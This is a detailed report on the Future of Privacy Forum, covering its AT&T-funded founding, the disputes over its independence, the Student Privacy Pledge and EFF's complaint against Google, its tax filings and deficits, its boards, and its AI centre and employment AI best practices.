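# The Future of Privacy Forum under Jules Polonetsky: structure, funding and its turn to AI

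## Founding and the first disputes over independence, 2008 to 2016

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, DC, that works on how companies and governments collect and use personal data. It brings company privacy officers together with academics, advocates and officials. It also publishes research and guidance, drafts codes of conduct, and advises its member companies and the officials who make the rules for them. Companies supply much of its money. Jules Polonetsky and Christopher Wolf launched it in November 2008, and Polonetsky leads it today. Critics began to question its independence in its first week.

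According to his biography on the Future of Privacy Forum website, Polonetsky worked on the staff of Charles Schumer, then a congressman, sat in the New York State legislature, and served as New York City's consumer affairs commissioner. He was then chief privacy officer, the executive responsible for a company's handling of personal data, at DoubleClick, which placed advertisements across many websites, and at the internet company AOL. In 2008 Wolf, a lawyer, chaired the privacy practice at the firm Proskauer Rose, where AT&T was a client. Within a year he had moved to Hogan & Hartson, which became Hogan Lovells in a 2010 merger.

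### Privacy rules and advertising money in 2008

The United States had no general federal privacy law in 2008. Separate statutes covered a few kinds of data, such as school records and information that websites collect from young children. For most other data, the country relied on self-regulation, in which companies or their trade groups write their own rules and publicly promise to follow them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, could pursue a company that broke such a promise because Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive practices, so a company that promised little ran less risk.

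People were debating behavioural advertising that year, which means choosing ads for a person based on the web pages they have visited. Advertising networks already did this with cookies, small files that let them recognise the same browser on different sites. Internet service providers, which carry all of a subscriber's traffic, saw a chance to do the same, and firms such as NebuAd offered to read that traffic and use it to target ads. These ads would have competed directly with Google's, as the advertising trade publication MediaPost explained in *AT&T Vs. Google On BT Battleground*. AT&T told Congress that the tracking done by ad networks raised "even greater privacy concerns" than anything a provider might do. MediaPost thought tracking by providers was the greater concern, because a provider will always see more of a person's browsing than Google can.

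On September 25, 2008, executives of AT&T, Verizon and Time Warner Cable told a Senate committee that they would not track subscribers for advertising unless the subscribers first opted in. They challenged Google and the rest of the industry to do the same. Most advertising companies tracked people by default and let them opt out. Proskauer (2008) noted that none of the three carriers then used such technology as internet providers. The promise therefore required no immediate change from them, while the same rule would have forced the ad networks to seek permission for tracking they already did. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, the ad networks' trade group, was meanwhile preparing its own self-regulation plan.

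### The launch and its critics

AT&T paid for the launch of FPF. Just before the launch, MediaPost's *AT&T Backs Privacy Group Led By Former AOL Exec* reported that Proskauer Rose was leading the effort and had picked Polonetsky to run the group. Proskauer Rose also ran Hands Off the Internet, which campaigned against net neutrality, the principle that carriers should treat all traffic alike. People familiar with the new group expected it to favour opt-in, AT&T's position, but Polonetsky declined to say what stance it might take.

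FPF was open about its funding. A blog post of November 25, *The Future Privacy Forum launched in Washington* (2008), reproduced the group's description of itself, which named AT&T as its "initial underwriter" and invited other companies to contribute. *A New Voice in Online Privacy* (Hart, 2008), the Washington Post's launch story, also named AT&T as sponsor. FPF reposted that story on its website with its founding agenda, which listed AT&T's commitment to affirmative consent first among the "major steps forward" by individual companies and also credited Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL. AT&T's place on the list shows how close the group was to its funder on the main issue of the day. FPF also conceded in the agenda that the financial crisis had, "rightly or wrongly", cast significant doubt on self-regulation.

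Polonetsky made his case for the group in a MediaPost interview, *The Future Of The Future of Privacy Forum*. He argued that trade groups look for a common denominator that suits many business models, while advocacy groups press for limits on data use. Nobody inside the industry, he said, was pushing for steps that would improve privacy and that businesses could afford. Company privacy officers had wish lists, but their projects lost out to ones that brought in revenue, and product teams did not want to be the only ones to act. He gave the example of ad server logs, which companies had no good reason to keep forever because no campaign runs forever. He also said that FPF would not be a self-regulatory association or issue a seal, and would not "be the ones to say here is the code of conduct".

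The formal launch took place on November 19 at the National Press Club. Future of Privacy Forum's *Reality Mining* (2008) lists a programme that included a sitting FTC commissioner, Pamela Jones Harbour, and a senior officer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had already responded, the day after the Post story. It described the group as made up of lawyers, scholars and "(wait for it)…corporate officials", and recalled that phone companies had given customers' records to the government without warrants and then obtained legal immunity. It also quoted the news site Talking Points Memo, which argued that companies could see stricter rules coming and were paying for a friendly advocacy group to keep those rules mild. The ACLU added that neither it nor the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), another civil liberties group,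 had heard of FPF before that week.

Some of this criticism was overstated. The ACLU described FPF as "funded and led by corporations", but one corporation funded it and two individuals led it, though one of them worked at that corporation's law firm. Not all privacy advocates stayed away, either. An EFF staff attorney appears on a version of FPF's advisory roster headed "2008", which must date from later because it lists Harbour as a former commissioner. The roster is weak evidence of independence, though, since FPF said its advisers served in a personal capacity and did not necessarily endorse its positions. Talking Points Memo's argument is harder to dismiss because it requires only that AT&T chose to fund people whose views already suited it, not that anyone at FPF acted in bad faith.

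On November 29 the Bangkok Post ran a column by Wolf titled "Google is Watching You". He warned that Google's services could follow people's movements, cited a 2007 Privacy International survey that had ranked Google last of 23 companies, and advised Google to "follow the example" of AT&T, Time Warner Cable and Verizon. Mark (2008), in *AT&T Launches Google Privacy Attack*, pointed out that the newspaper identified Wolf as a Proskauer lawyer, but that neither the newspaper nor Wolf disclosed that the firm represented all three companies he recommended, or that he co-chaired a group with AT&T funding.

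The angriest reply came from Mike Zaneis, the Interactive Advertising Bureau's vice president for public policy, who said in MediaPost's *Gloves Come Off* that FPF had shown itself to be "a shill for their sole funder, AT&T" in a covert war on internet advertising. Zaneis represented a rival industry whose members stood to lose from an opt-in rule, and the IAB had a competing plan on the way, so his motives should be treated with as much scepticism as Wolf's. Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, a consumer advocacy group, had no such stake but was nearly as harsh. He called FPF "a stalking horse for AT&T's ambition to undermine Google" and said it should have to register as an AT&T lobbyist.

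Polonetsky answered that the column did not reflect FPF's views, but he did not address the group's funding. MediaPost found it hard to separate a co-chair's opinions from his organisation. It noted that the previous week FPF had advised consumers to delete their cookies or use a Microsoft browser to prevent tracking for ads, advice that affected the ad companies but not the carriers.

Zaneis was apparently right that AT&T was FPF's sole funder at that date, since FPF's own text named no other. By May 2009 the Future of Privacy Forum (2009) was listing nine supporters: AOL, AT&T, eBay, Facebook, Intel, Nielsen, TRUSTe, Verizon and Yahoo. An October 2009 release from the Future of Privacy Forum added Deloitte and Microsoft and no longer listed TRUSTe. A later, undated list, preserved on a page titled Kantara Initiative's *Future of Privacy Forum*, has 22 names, including Google. The law professor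 Peter Swire, then a senior fellow at FPF, also thanked Google for helping to fund his research there on government access to personal data, in Swire (2012), in *The Future of Privacy Forum*. Within about four years, then, Google was funding some of FPF's work, and the critics' charge that FPF served AT&T against Google had lost its basis. The new worry was that FPF depended on many of the companies whose conduct it discussed, and the next dispute involved one of them.

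### The Student Privacy Pledge

In October 2014 FPF published a code of conduct, which Polonetsky had said in 2008 it would not do. It wrote the Student Privacy Pledge with the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade association, for companies that handle data about schoolchildren. The industry was under pressure because protests by parents and educators had forced inBloom, a service meant to store up to 400 pieces of information about each student, to close, and California had passed a strict student privacy law a month earlier (Molnar, 2014, *Ed-Tech Companies Pledge Data-Privacy Protections, Draw Skepticism*). Two members of Congress, Jared Polis and Luke Messer, had brought the parties together. Messer said the principles would inform the debate over "what, if any, legislative remedy" was needed. SIIA believed the rules could be updated without new legislation.

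Fourteen organisations, including Microsoft, initially signed the student privacy pledge, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *K-12 Student Privacy Pledge Announced* (2014). The pledge had twelve commitments. Signers promised not to sell student information or use it to target ads based on behaviour. They would collect and use it only for purposes that a school, parent or student had authorised, build no personal profile of a student for any other purpose, and keep the data no longer than those purposes required. Parents would be able to see and correct their children's records.

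FPF and SIIA created no new body to enforce the pledge. Signing it was a public statement, so a company that signed and then broke it could face an FTC case for deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The Future of Privacy Forum (2015) stressed that state attorneys general could also bring cases. Khaliah Barnes of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, agreed that signatories could face such cases, but told Molnar that this enforcement works only company by company and that countless firms had not signed. She did not consider the pledge a substitute for legislation. Leonie Haimson, a co-chair of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, wanted legally enforceable rules on parental notice and consent.

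Google stayed out at first and signed in January 2015, after sustained criticism. That November, FPF announced that 200 companies had joined and that President Obama had endorsed the pledge. On December 1 EFF asked the FTC to act against Google for breaking it. Cardozo and Cope (2015), in *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief*, alleged three breaches:

- While students were logged in to their school accounts, Google recorded what they did on its non-educational services, including their searches and the YouTube videos they watched. It used the records to improve its products and to target ads within those services.
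- Chrome Sync was on by default on Chromebooks, the cheap laptops that Google supplied to schools. This feature copies a user's browsing history, bookmarks and passwords to Google's servers so that the user can move between machines. Google had told EFF that it used the resulting data, in aggregated and anonymised form, to improve its products.
- Google's control panel let school administrators switch on such collection for every student, and let them allow outside websites to track students' locations.

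EFF wanted the FTC to make Google destroy the data, or else to order it out of the pledge.

Polonetsky rejected the complaint the same day. In a statement, he said that the Future of Privacy Forum had reviewed it and did "not believe it has merit". He wrote that school administrators controlled Chrome Sync, that parents or students could also change the setting, and that many schools needed the feature because several students shared one machine. He understood that Google did not use the data for behavioural advertising and that all other uses were "aggregated and anonymous". In his view, the complaint did not concern any use of data that the pledge restricted.

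Nearly all of that answers the second allegation, and Cardozo and Cope had anticipated much of it. They granted that a family could turn Chrome Sync off but said this took technical skill. They also argued that improving Google's products was not an educational purpose, even if Google anonymised the data first. Polonetsky did not specifically address the ads on Google's other services or the location setting. According to THE Journal's *EFF Complaint Charges Google with Collecting Student Data Despite Privacy Pledge* (2015), EFF said Google had told the group it would soon disable the Chrome Sync default.

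The disagreement was about two definitions in the pledge. "Student personal information" meant data that a company both collected and maintained on an individual level and linked to an identifiable student. A company counted as a "school service provider" only for products "designed and marketed" for schools. SIIA argued that signers could therefore collect data about students on general-audience sites, even when the students used their school accounts. EFF replied in a 2016 follow-up that the pledge should apply wherever a school login made the collection possible, and urged FPF and SIIA to rewrite both definitions. Polonetsky's narrow reading may well have fit the text better, but most parents would not have understood a promise to use their children's data only for school that way. Under his reading, the pledge protected students much less than its headline commitments suggested.

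FPF was also poorly placed to judge the complaint. It had written the pledge, was promoting it, and had taken money from Google, the company accused. Polonetsky's statement did not mention the money. This does not prove that the money shaped his view, since he might have defended his own drafting just as firmly without it. Another think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2015), supported him and called the complaint baseless, but this did not settle the matter, because it cited the fact that the pledge's own drafters had denounced the complaint. The FTC could have given an outside ruling, but EFF reported in 2016 that the agency had yet to act, and no decision on the complaint appears to have followed.

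FPF revised the pledge in 2020, and EFF found familiar faults in the new version. Rob Ferrari (2021), an EFF legal intern and the critique's lead author, noted that companies could still do as they liked with "de-identified" data, a term the pledge left undefined, and that FPF apparently had no system for regularly checking whether signers complied. The FTC had reviewed 66 consumer privacy cases since the start of 2018, none of which was mainly about students.

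FPF did occasionally expel signers. In 2022 it removed Illuminate Education after a data breach and referred the company to the FTC and the attorneys general of California and New York. It did so because Illuminate would not state that it had encrypted all its student data, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Drops Illuminate Education from Student Privacy Pledge*. It later removed PowerSchool, which had apparently left a breached account without multi-factor authentication and, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Removes PowerSchool from Student Privacy Pledge*, supplied no further information within a 30-day review. Both breaches were already public when FPF began its reviews, which fits Ferrari's point about the lack of routine checks. Still, these were real sanctions, and the Illuminate referral used the same legal route EFF had tried against Google.

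FPF retired the pledge on April 25, 2025, after nearly 500 companies had signed. By then, more than 40 states had passed student privacy laws that bind education technology companies whether or not they signed it, and many of those laws go further than the pledge did, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025) acknowledges. John Verdi, FPF's senior vice president for policy, gave a second reason in Mollenkamp's *Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away* (2025): the pledge was not designed for the problems that AI raises, and he thought it better to build rules for those from the ground up. Former signers remain legally bound by their promises for any data they collected as signers.

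## Who pays for FPF and how it is organised, 2011 to 2026

AT&T paid for FPF's launch in 2008. By 2020 FPF's annual income was nearly $10 million, just over half of it from membership fees paid by about 200 companies and other organisations. Foundations and federal agencies gave much of the rest. For most of its history FPF has consisted of two legal entities, so anyone tracing the money needs the tax filings of both.

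### From a social welfare group to a charity

The original Future of Privacy Forum was a 501(c)(4), the US tax category for social welfare groups, which may lobby freely. The FPF Education and Innovation Foundation, a 501(c)(3) charity, joined it in 2011. Charities may do only limited lobbying, but gifts to them are tax-deductible, and private foundations can fund them with much less paperwork.

The charity was tiny at first. It took in $135,000 in 2011 and only $5,000 in 2013, according to ProPublica's *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation*, which summarises its Forms 990, the yearly public tax returns of US nonprofits. The older body had revenue of $2.2 million in 2013, but the charity overtook it in 2017. The older body paid most of Polonetsky's salary in 2017, and the charity paid most of it in 2018. ProPublica's *Future Of Privacy Forum*, the matching page for the older body, shows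 spending of $2.5 million in 2020, no spending in 2023, and no assets at the end of 2024.

The two bodies shared a chief executive and several directors, and they lent each other money. Future of Privacy Forum's *Financial Statements* (2018), the older body's audited accounts, show that the charity owed it $17,904 at the end of 2017. A year later the charity owed $750,680, according to Civic Intelligence's *Fpf Education and Innovation Foundation*, which republishes tax data.

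The older body had $3,253,502 left to dispose of in 2024, and the charity's net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) ended the year exactly that much higher than its opening balance and losses would imply. The older body almost certainly gave the charity its whole reserve.

FPF gave up the legal form that allowed unlimited lobbying when it closed the older body. This had a limited effect on its daily work, because tax law does not count nonpartisan analysis of a bill as lobbying. The charity reported no lobbying in 2018.

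### Three years of losses

The charity's income more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 and then levelled off, while its costs kept rising.

| Year | Revenue ($m) | Expenses ($m) | Surplus or deficit ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.8 | 3.9 | −0.1 | 2.6 |
| 2019 | 7.5 | 5.6 | +2.0 | 4.5 |
| 2020 | 9.1 | 7.4 | +1.7 | 6.2 |
| 2021 | 9.8 | 9.1 | +0.7 | 7.0 |
| 2022 | 10.8 | 12.4 | −1.6 | 5.4 |
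| 2023 | 9.1 | 13.2 | −4.0 | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 9.9 | 14.4 | −4.5 | 0.1 |

Accounting rules could explain some of the deficits. When a funder firmly commits money over several years, a US nonprofit generally records the whole sum as revenue at once, then appears to lose money in later years as it spends the grant. The charity has had grants of this kind. In 2017 it took in $4.0 million and spent $1.4 million, and donors had reserved nearly all of what remained for particular purposes or periods.

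Early booking cannot explain all of the later losses, because the charity lost $10.1 million from 2022 to 2024 but had only $7.0 million in net assets at the end of 2021. Rising costs were a bigger factor, as revenue was almost the same in 2024 as in 2021 while expenses were 58% higher. Salaries for staff below the executive level made up about half of the increase in expenses between 2021 and 2023. Polonetsky's pay from the two bodies, before benefits, rose from about $538,000 in 2019 to $742,000 in 2024.

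The 2022 deficit overstates the loss, because the older body received $1.3 million in contributions that year and the two together lost only $0.4 million. Their combined losses were $3.9 million in 2023 and $4.4 million in 2024. The charity ended 2024 with $139,194 including the older body's reserve, and would have owed $3.1 million more than it owned without it. That $139,194 would cover less than four days of spending, so the charity could hardly afford to lose many members.

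### What members pay and what they get

FPF raised its fees in 2026. The table compares its fee page from February with the one from August.

| Level | February 2026 | August 2026 | Main benefits in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter (start-ups and nonprofits only) | $10,000 | $15,000 | Topic groups and a monthly call on privacy developments |
| Advisory Board Member | $25,000 | $35,000 | A seat on the Advisory Board, its annual meeting, a network of senior privacy executives, tracking of new laws, and training |
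| Chair's Council | $50,000 | $50,000 | Briefings for the company's staff and managers, and membership of one regional council |
| Guardian | $100,000 or more | $100,000 or more | Management briefings in person, guidance on public policy, and consultation on internal programmes or product reviews |

The page named thirteen topic groups in February and eight in August, so members now get fewer for the higher price. FPF also moved product consultation from the $50,000 level to the $100,000 level. This benefit raises the most serious question about FPF's independence, because its staff may advise a company privately on a product and later comment publicly on the rules that govern it. FPF openly offers the service, but the supporter list in its *2020 Annual Report* is alphabetical and gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell which companies paid for consultation.

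The same report puts the combined income of both bodies in 2020 at $9.72 million. Membership brought in $5.09 million, or 52%. Grants came to $2.55 million and other contributions to $1.59 million, with small sums from consulting and events. The list has about 200 corporate supporters, including some law firms, trade associations and nonprofits. Membership income therefore averaged roughly $25,000 per supporter, the price of an Advisory Board seat.

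If 200 members paid that average of $25,000 each in 2023, they gave $5 million, about 60% of the charity's $8.4 million in contributions that year. This estimate assumes that neither the number of members nor the average fee had changed much since 2020. It also assumes that the charity records fees as contributions. It clearly did in 2020, because it must have received at least $4.5 million of that year's membership fees, and nearly all the revenue it reported was contributions.

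FPF claimed more than 220 member organisations in its *2024 Annual Report* (2026), which would raise the estimate to $5.5 million. If none left over the price, charging 200 members an extra $10,000 each would bring in $2 million a year, less than half of the 2024 deficit.

### Foundations, government and the "over 90%" statement

Five private foundations supported FPF in 2020: the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and Schmidt Futures. The Sloan Foundation paid for work on how companies can share data with academic researchers, including an annual award. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation funded a project on the privacy and fairness of digital contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2024 the Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative supported FPF's programme on young people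 and education.

Granted AI, a grants database that draws on foundations' tax returns, lists a total of $8.7 million in grants to FPF from four foundations. The total includes $1 million that Chan Zuckerberg gave in 2024 for general operations, meaning FPF could spend it as it chose.

Foundation money makes FPF less dependent on membership fees, but much of it comes from technology fortunes. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, founded the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative with his wife, and Schmidt Futures was the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The foundations are legally separate from the companies, and Gates had left Microsoft's board by 2020, but a grant from Zuckerberg's philanthropy does little to offset any influence Meta has through its fees.

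On February 25, 2025, Polonetsky wrote that FPF was proud to get "over 90%" of its money from the private sector. He was responding to opponents of state AI laws who had pointed to FPF's government grants. His statement now appears on a Future of Privacy Forum (2024) page about its work with state lawmakers. He wrote that the government money paid for training on cross-border data flows and for work on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse or share data while revealing less about individuals, and that none of it supported FPF's work on state legislation.

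The statement is plausible for 2024. Form 990 has a separate line for government grants. *FPF Education and Innovation Foundation*, a page on the fundraising database Impala, puts them at under 5% of the charity's revenue that year, or less than about $500,000. The page is partly machine-written, so this is fairly weak support.

The claim is less certain over a longer period. Granted AI counts $12.6 million in federal awards from three agencies, equal to about a fifth of the charity's total revenue from 2018 to 2024. Such totals often include money promised but not yet paid, so the federal money received may be a far smaller share.

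Polonetsky's "private sector" figure holds only if it includes foundations. Grants made up 26% of FPF's income in 2020, so companies supplied at most 74% that year. In 2024 the Chan Zuckerberg grant alone was worth about a tenth of the charity's revenue. His figure therefore means that less than 10% came from government. That was a fair answer to the critics he had in mind, but FPF's earlier critics had objected to company money, and a reader who took the figure as the corporate share would get too high a number.

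### Bloomberg Law on Google and Facebook

In November 2019 Bloomberg Law published *Facebook, Google Donate Heavily to Privacy Advocacy Groups* (Stoller, 2019). Stoller examined seven organisations working on privacy law and counted $1.5 million in donations from Facebook and Google over the 18 months to the end of 2018. He thought the true total was much higher. By December 3 Bloomberg Law had revised the article and retitled it *Facebook, Google Fund Groups Shaping Federal Privacy Debate* (2019).

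Google and Facebook each gave FPF $25,000 in 2018, the same amount that an Advisory Board seat later cost. The combined $50,000 was about 3% of Stoller's total and 1% of the revenue of FPF's two bodies. The Center for Democracy and Technology received $760,000 from the two companies that year.

Stoller nevertheless reported that FPF's positions matched what both companies wanted, above all a federal privacy law that would override state laws. He also noted that Google was a client of Hogan Lovells, the law firm where Wolf, then FPF's board chairman, still worked. Wolf did not respond to his questions. FPF's spokesman, Nat Wood, replied that "no individual company provides a significant percentage of our support" and that national foundations also supported it.

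The numbers support Wood's reply, but it addresses only individual companies. Many of FPF's members do business across the country and would probably prefer one federal law to dozens of state laws. FPF could lose any one of them without much harm and still be reluctant to take a position that most of them disliked.

A group can take a company's money and still act against it. Google gave EFF $325,000 in 2015, the year EFF asked the FTC to act against Google over the student privacy pledge. But EFF gets most of its money from individual donors, and its strategy director, Danny O'Brien, told Stoller that "we would be fine" without money from the two companies. FPF could not do without the money it gets from its corporate members as a group.

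### The two boards

The Board of Directors legally governs FPF. Wolf led it until March 2024, and Alan Raul, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, took over in April. Several board members are professors, including the privacy scholars Anita Allen and Danielle Citron. Others came from member companies: when FPF published its 2020 report, Jane Horvath was Apple's chief privacy officer, Tom Moore was AT&T's, and David Hoffman directed data policy at Intel.

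In 2025 FPF announced the election of four directors with similar careers:

- Anne Bradley had been chief privacy officer at Nike.
- Peter Lefkowitz had held that post at Oracle, GE and Citrix.
- Harriet Pearson had held it at IBM and later led the cybersecurity practice at Hogan Lovells.
- Nuala O'Connor had worked for Amazon and Walmart, but had also run the Center for Democracy and Technology.

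In its announcement, FPF credits the board with keeping its work "expert-driven and independent". According to the announcement, none of the four still worked for a large company that collects personal data, so no such employer could press them directly. But they had spent much of their careers in the jobs that FPF's members do now, and they may well see privacy problems much as those members do.

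In its 2018 Form 990, the charity counted eight of its nine voting directors as independent. On that form, "independent" means roughly that a director receives no substantial pay from the organisation and has no significant business dealings with it. Directors with close ties to its funders can still qualify. The charity also reported that it had a conflict-of-interest policy and that its board reviewed the chief executive's salary.

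The Advisory Board is far larger and has no governing power. By a rough count, Future of Privacy Forum's *Advisory Board* listed about 285 people in August 2026, including three who have died. About 55 work at universities and fewer than 20 at advocacy groups or think tanks. Nearly all the others come from companies, law firms, trade associations and consultancies. The list includes officers of OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and TikTok, but none from Google or AT&T. The digital rights groups Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy and Technology are represented, but EFF and the ACLU are not.

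FPF's disclaimer says that advisers serve in a personal capacity. This is easy to accept for academics and advocates, but it fits company officers less well, because their company's fee includes the seat and a successor often takes it over. For example, Julie Brill was the adviser from Microsoft in 2021, and by 2026 Cari Benn had replaced her. Brill, who had left Microsoft, became a senior fellow at FPF.

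Advisers meet once a year in Washington, and 101 of them came in 2024. FPF wrote in 2020 that the two boards' input keeps its work "independent of any single stakeholder or stakeholder group". Businesses and their lawyers hold nearly three-quarters of the Advisory Board's seats, so its make-up supports the claim of independence from any single stakeholder better than the claim of independence from any stakeholder group.

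### Offices in Washington, Brussels and beyond

FPF is based in Washington and has offices in Brussels and Singapore. Its 2020 report names Rob van Eijk as managing director for Europe, and the Future of Privacy Forum's undated directory, *Staff*, still lists him in that post. The European team explains EU law to companies and US practice to European officials. In 2020 FPF published a comparison of the plans of twelve European data protection authorities, the regulators that enforce the EU's privacy law. It also ran classes for regulators and their staff on technologies such as machine learning and facial recognition.

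Each year FPF holds the Brussels Privacy Symposium with the Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. At the fourth, held online in December 2020, academics, regulators and company privacy officers discussed how EU law treats personal data used in scientific research. Polonetsky convened it with Christopher Kuner, then co-chair of the Hub. FPF's staff directory lists Kuner as a senior fellow.

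The directory lists Josh Lee Kok Thong as head of the Asia-Pacific work, which includes a privacy symposium in Japan. In Israel, FPF has worked through an affiliate, the Israel Tech Policy Institute. In February 2026 the fee page still included an invitation for members to support the institute. The August version no longer mentioned the institute and offered a new regional council for Africa.

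## AI becomes a main programme, 2018 to 2024

In June 2024, during its third straight year of losses, FPF opened a Center for Artificial Intelligence. Its staff had briefed privacy regulators from around the world on AI as early as 2017, according to FPF's *The FPF Center for Artificial Intelligence*.

A privacy group had good reason to take up AI. Developers train models on huge datasets, much of them about people, and privacy law already limits how companies gather and reuse such data. EU law also restricts fully automated decisions about people. In *A regulatory roadmap to AI and privacy*, published by the IAPP, the main professional association of privacy officers, the law professor Daniel Solove argued that AI enlarges or remixes old privacy problems, so lawmakers should repair privacy law as well as pass AI laws. Hahn and Alva (2026), in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance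 Work*, observed that regulators now apply familiar privacy principles to AI rather than treating it as a special case.

Companies were also making their existing privacy officers responsible for AI. According to IAPP's *Report on responsible AI and privacy governance* (2023), 40% of organisations built their assessments of algorithms on their privacy assessments. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), an FPF report, found that a growing number of companies were asking their chief privacy officers to lead AI governance, though privacy teams were not usually set up to do it alone. If FPF had stayed out of AI, it would have become less useful to the people who attend its meetings.

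### Early papers and testimony

Brenda Leong, an FPF lawyer, led much of the early work as director of AI and ethics. In September 2019, FPF and Immuta, a data software company, published a white paper on the privacy and security risks of machine learning systems. In a second paper, they gave guidance on building data protection into each stage of a model's life.

Leong also testified to Congress on facial recognition and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, called for an opt-in consent standard. AT&T had accepted that standard for ad tracking in 2008, but the advertising industry had resisted it. FPF was therefore willing to ask for a rule that some of its members would probably have found costly. Leong later sent a written statement on machine learning in financial services to a House task force on AI.

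After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies needed rules for their own staff as well as for their products. FPF wrote a checklist for organisations drafting internal policies on generative AI, and in 2024 added material on high-risk uses and recent enforcement cases. In 2023 FPF briefed members of Congress on AI in the workplace, the subject of its most detailed guidance.

### The employment best practices

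In September 2023, FPF published *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* with ADP, Indeed, LinkedIn and Workday, all of which make hiring or employment software. Workday described the document as the result of a yearlong partnership. In a recording from ADP, a speaker apparently from FPF mentioned extensive consultation with academic and technical experts, and said the companies would benefit from following the practices because they could tell potential clients that they did.

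The document divides duties between developers, which make AI tools, and deployers, which are mostly employers. It covers tools with a legal, decisive or similarly significant effect on recruitment, hiring, promotion or dismissal. An employer that only changes settings supplied with the software does not count as a developer.

FPF asks developers to test their tools "to the best of their ability" for unintended bias by race, gender, disability, age and several other characteristics. It asks employers to find out how the developer tested the tool and whether their own use of it adds risks. If it does, employers should assess that use themselves. Developers should give them the data they need for testing, where confidentiality allows, or run the tests for them.

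The usual method is disparate impact testing, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, whatever the employer intended. US agencies apply a four-fifths rule. If a tool selects 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, and agencies generally regard a figure below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. FPF treats the rule as a minimum. It also acknowledges that this method is not standard for disability or sexual orientation, and that a tool can pass the test without measuring anything relevant to the job. Testing also creates a privacy problem, because it requires sensitive data, such as race or health, that privacy law protects most strictly.

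FPF opposes secret use of AI in consequential decisions. It says employers should tell applicants and staff when they are dealing with an AI tool, what it is for, how its developer trained it and how it fits into the decision. Employers should also disclose how far they share personal data or use it for training, and what alternatives people have. FPF qualifies most of these disclosures with "when applicable" and allows companies to withhold trade secrets. An applicant would learn how the tool works in general, but not necessarily why it gave them a low rating.

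FPF's guidance holds that AI should support human judgement in these decisions, not replace it, and that people should remain accountable for the outcome. But FPF does not ask employers to let every rejected applicant appeal to a person. It notes that the law may require an alternative procedure, for instance for people with disabilities, and adds that alternatives may not be practicable for recommendations or search results, which are a large part of what LinkedIn and Indeed provide. The guidance therefore does not guarantee human review for a candidate whom a tool ranks too low for any recruiter to notice.

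FPF's summary is stricter than its full text on tools that infer emotions or analyse faces. In the summary, FPF says organisations should not use them in hiring "absent public disclosures" that support their efficacy and fairness. In the full text, it asks for "extreme caution" and accepts such tools if the company states their purpose and publishes a summary of its evidence. The company may produce that evidence itself.

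The best practices are voluntary except where existing law already requires them. Signers of the student privacy pledge made a public promise, and the FTC could pursue them for breaking it. FPF apparently created no list of signers for the best practices, though Workday invited other organisations to endorse them in FPF's announcement.

FPF also left out third-party audits, which left the companies that sell and use the tools to decide whether they are fair. It explained in an endnote that AI auditors had no agreed technical standards, common criteria or binding professional rules, and that later editions might include audits once those existed. This was a fair account of the field in 2023, but two months earlier New York City had begun enforcing a law that requires an independent bias audit of many such tools.

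The announcement names no union or civil rights group as a co-author, although FPF drew on principles for hiring technology that civil rights groups had written. Such groups do not appear to have criticised the best practices publicly, but they would have had grounds to object to Workday's role in writing them. In February 2023 a job applicant, Derek Mobley, sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this, and was defending the case while it helped write the best practices.

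FPF updated the document in August 2026 to cover generative AI and agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. LinkedIn and Workday took part again, and Dayforce, UKG and Beamery joined. *FPF and Leading Companies Release Risk Assessment Framework and Updated Best Practices* describes safeguards that increase with the sensitivity of the data, the system's autonomy, its closeness to the decision and the seriousness of the outcome. Stacey Gray, senior director of the Center for AI, said that auditing, monitoring after release and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) were "no longer optional". This is a clear change from 2023, but companies still choose whether to follow the document.

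### The Center for AI and its Leadership Council

The Center for AI formally opened on June 5, 2024, at an FPF conference in Washington, where Anne J. Flanagan, FPF's vice president for AI, spoke for it. FPF promised to help member companies through best practices, research and the tracking of new laws, and to be a "trusted evidence-based source of information for policymakers". These two jobs can conflict when a member wants the cheapest way to comply with a rule and a lawmaker needs to hear that the rule is too weak.

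In 2024, FPF compared generative AI rules in five Asia-Pacific countries and analysed Colorado's new AI law. The Senate Commerce Committee (2025) listed FPF's 2024 submissions and responses to six federal agencies, on subjects from AI in transport to labelling synthetic content.

The Center also has a Leadership Council of outside advisers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Center for Artificial Intelligence* lists 30 founding members, 18 of whom work for companies.

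| Sector | Members | Affiliations |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 18 | Adobe, Amazon, Booking Holdings, Cisco, eBay, Google, IBM, Johnson & Johnson, Logitech, Mastercard, McGraw Hill, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, PwC, Salesforce, Visa, Workday |
| Universities | 4 | California (Davis), Edinburgh, Leiden, National University of Singapore |
| Governments, regulators and the UN | 4 | Connecticut State Senate, Dubai International Financial Centre Authority, Italian Data Protection Authority, UN advisory body on AI |
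| Think tanks and other bodies | 4 | American Enterprise Institute, Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Rwanda, Information Accountability Foundation, Singapore Academy of Law |

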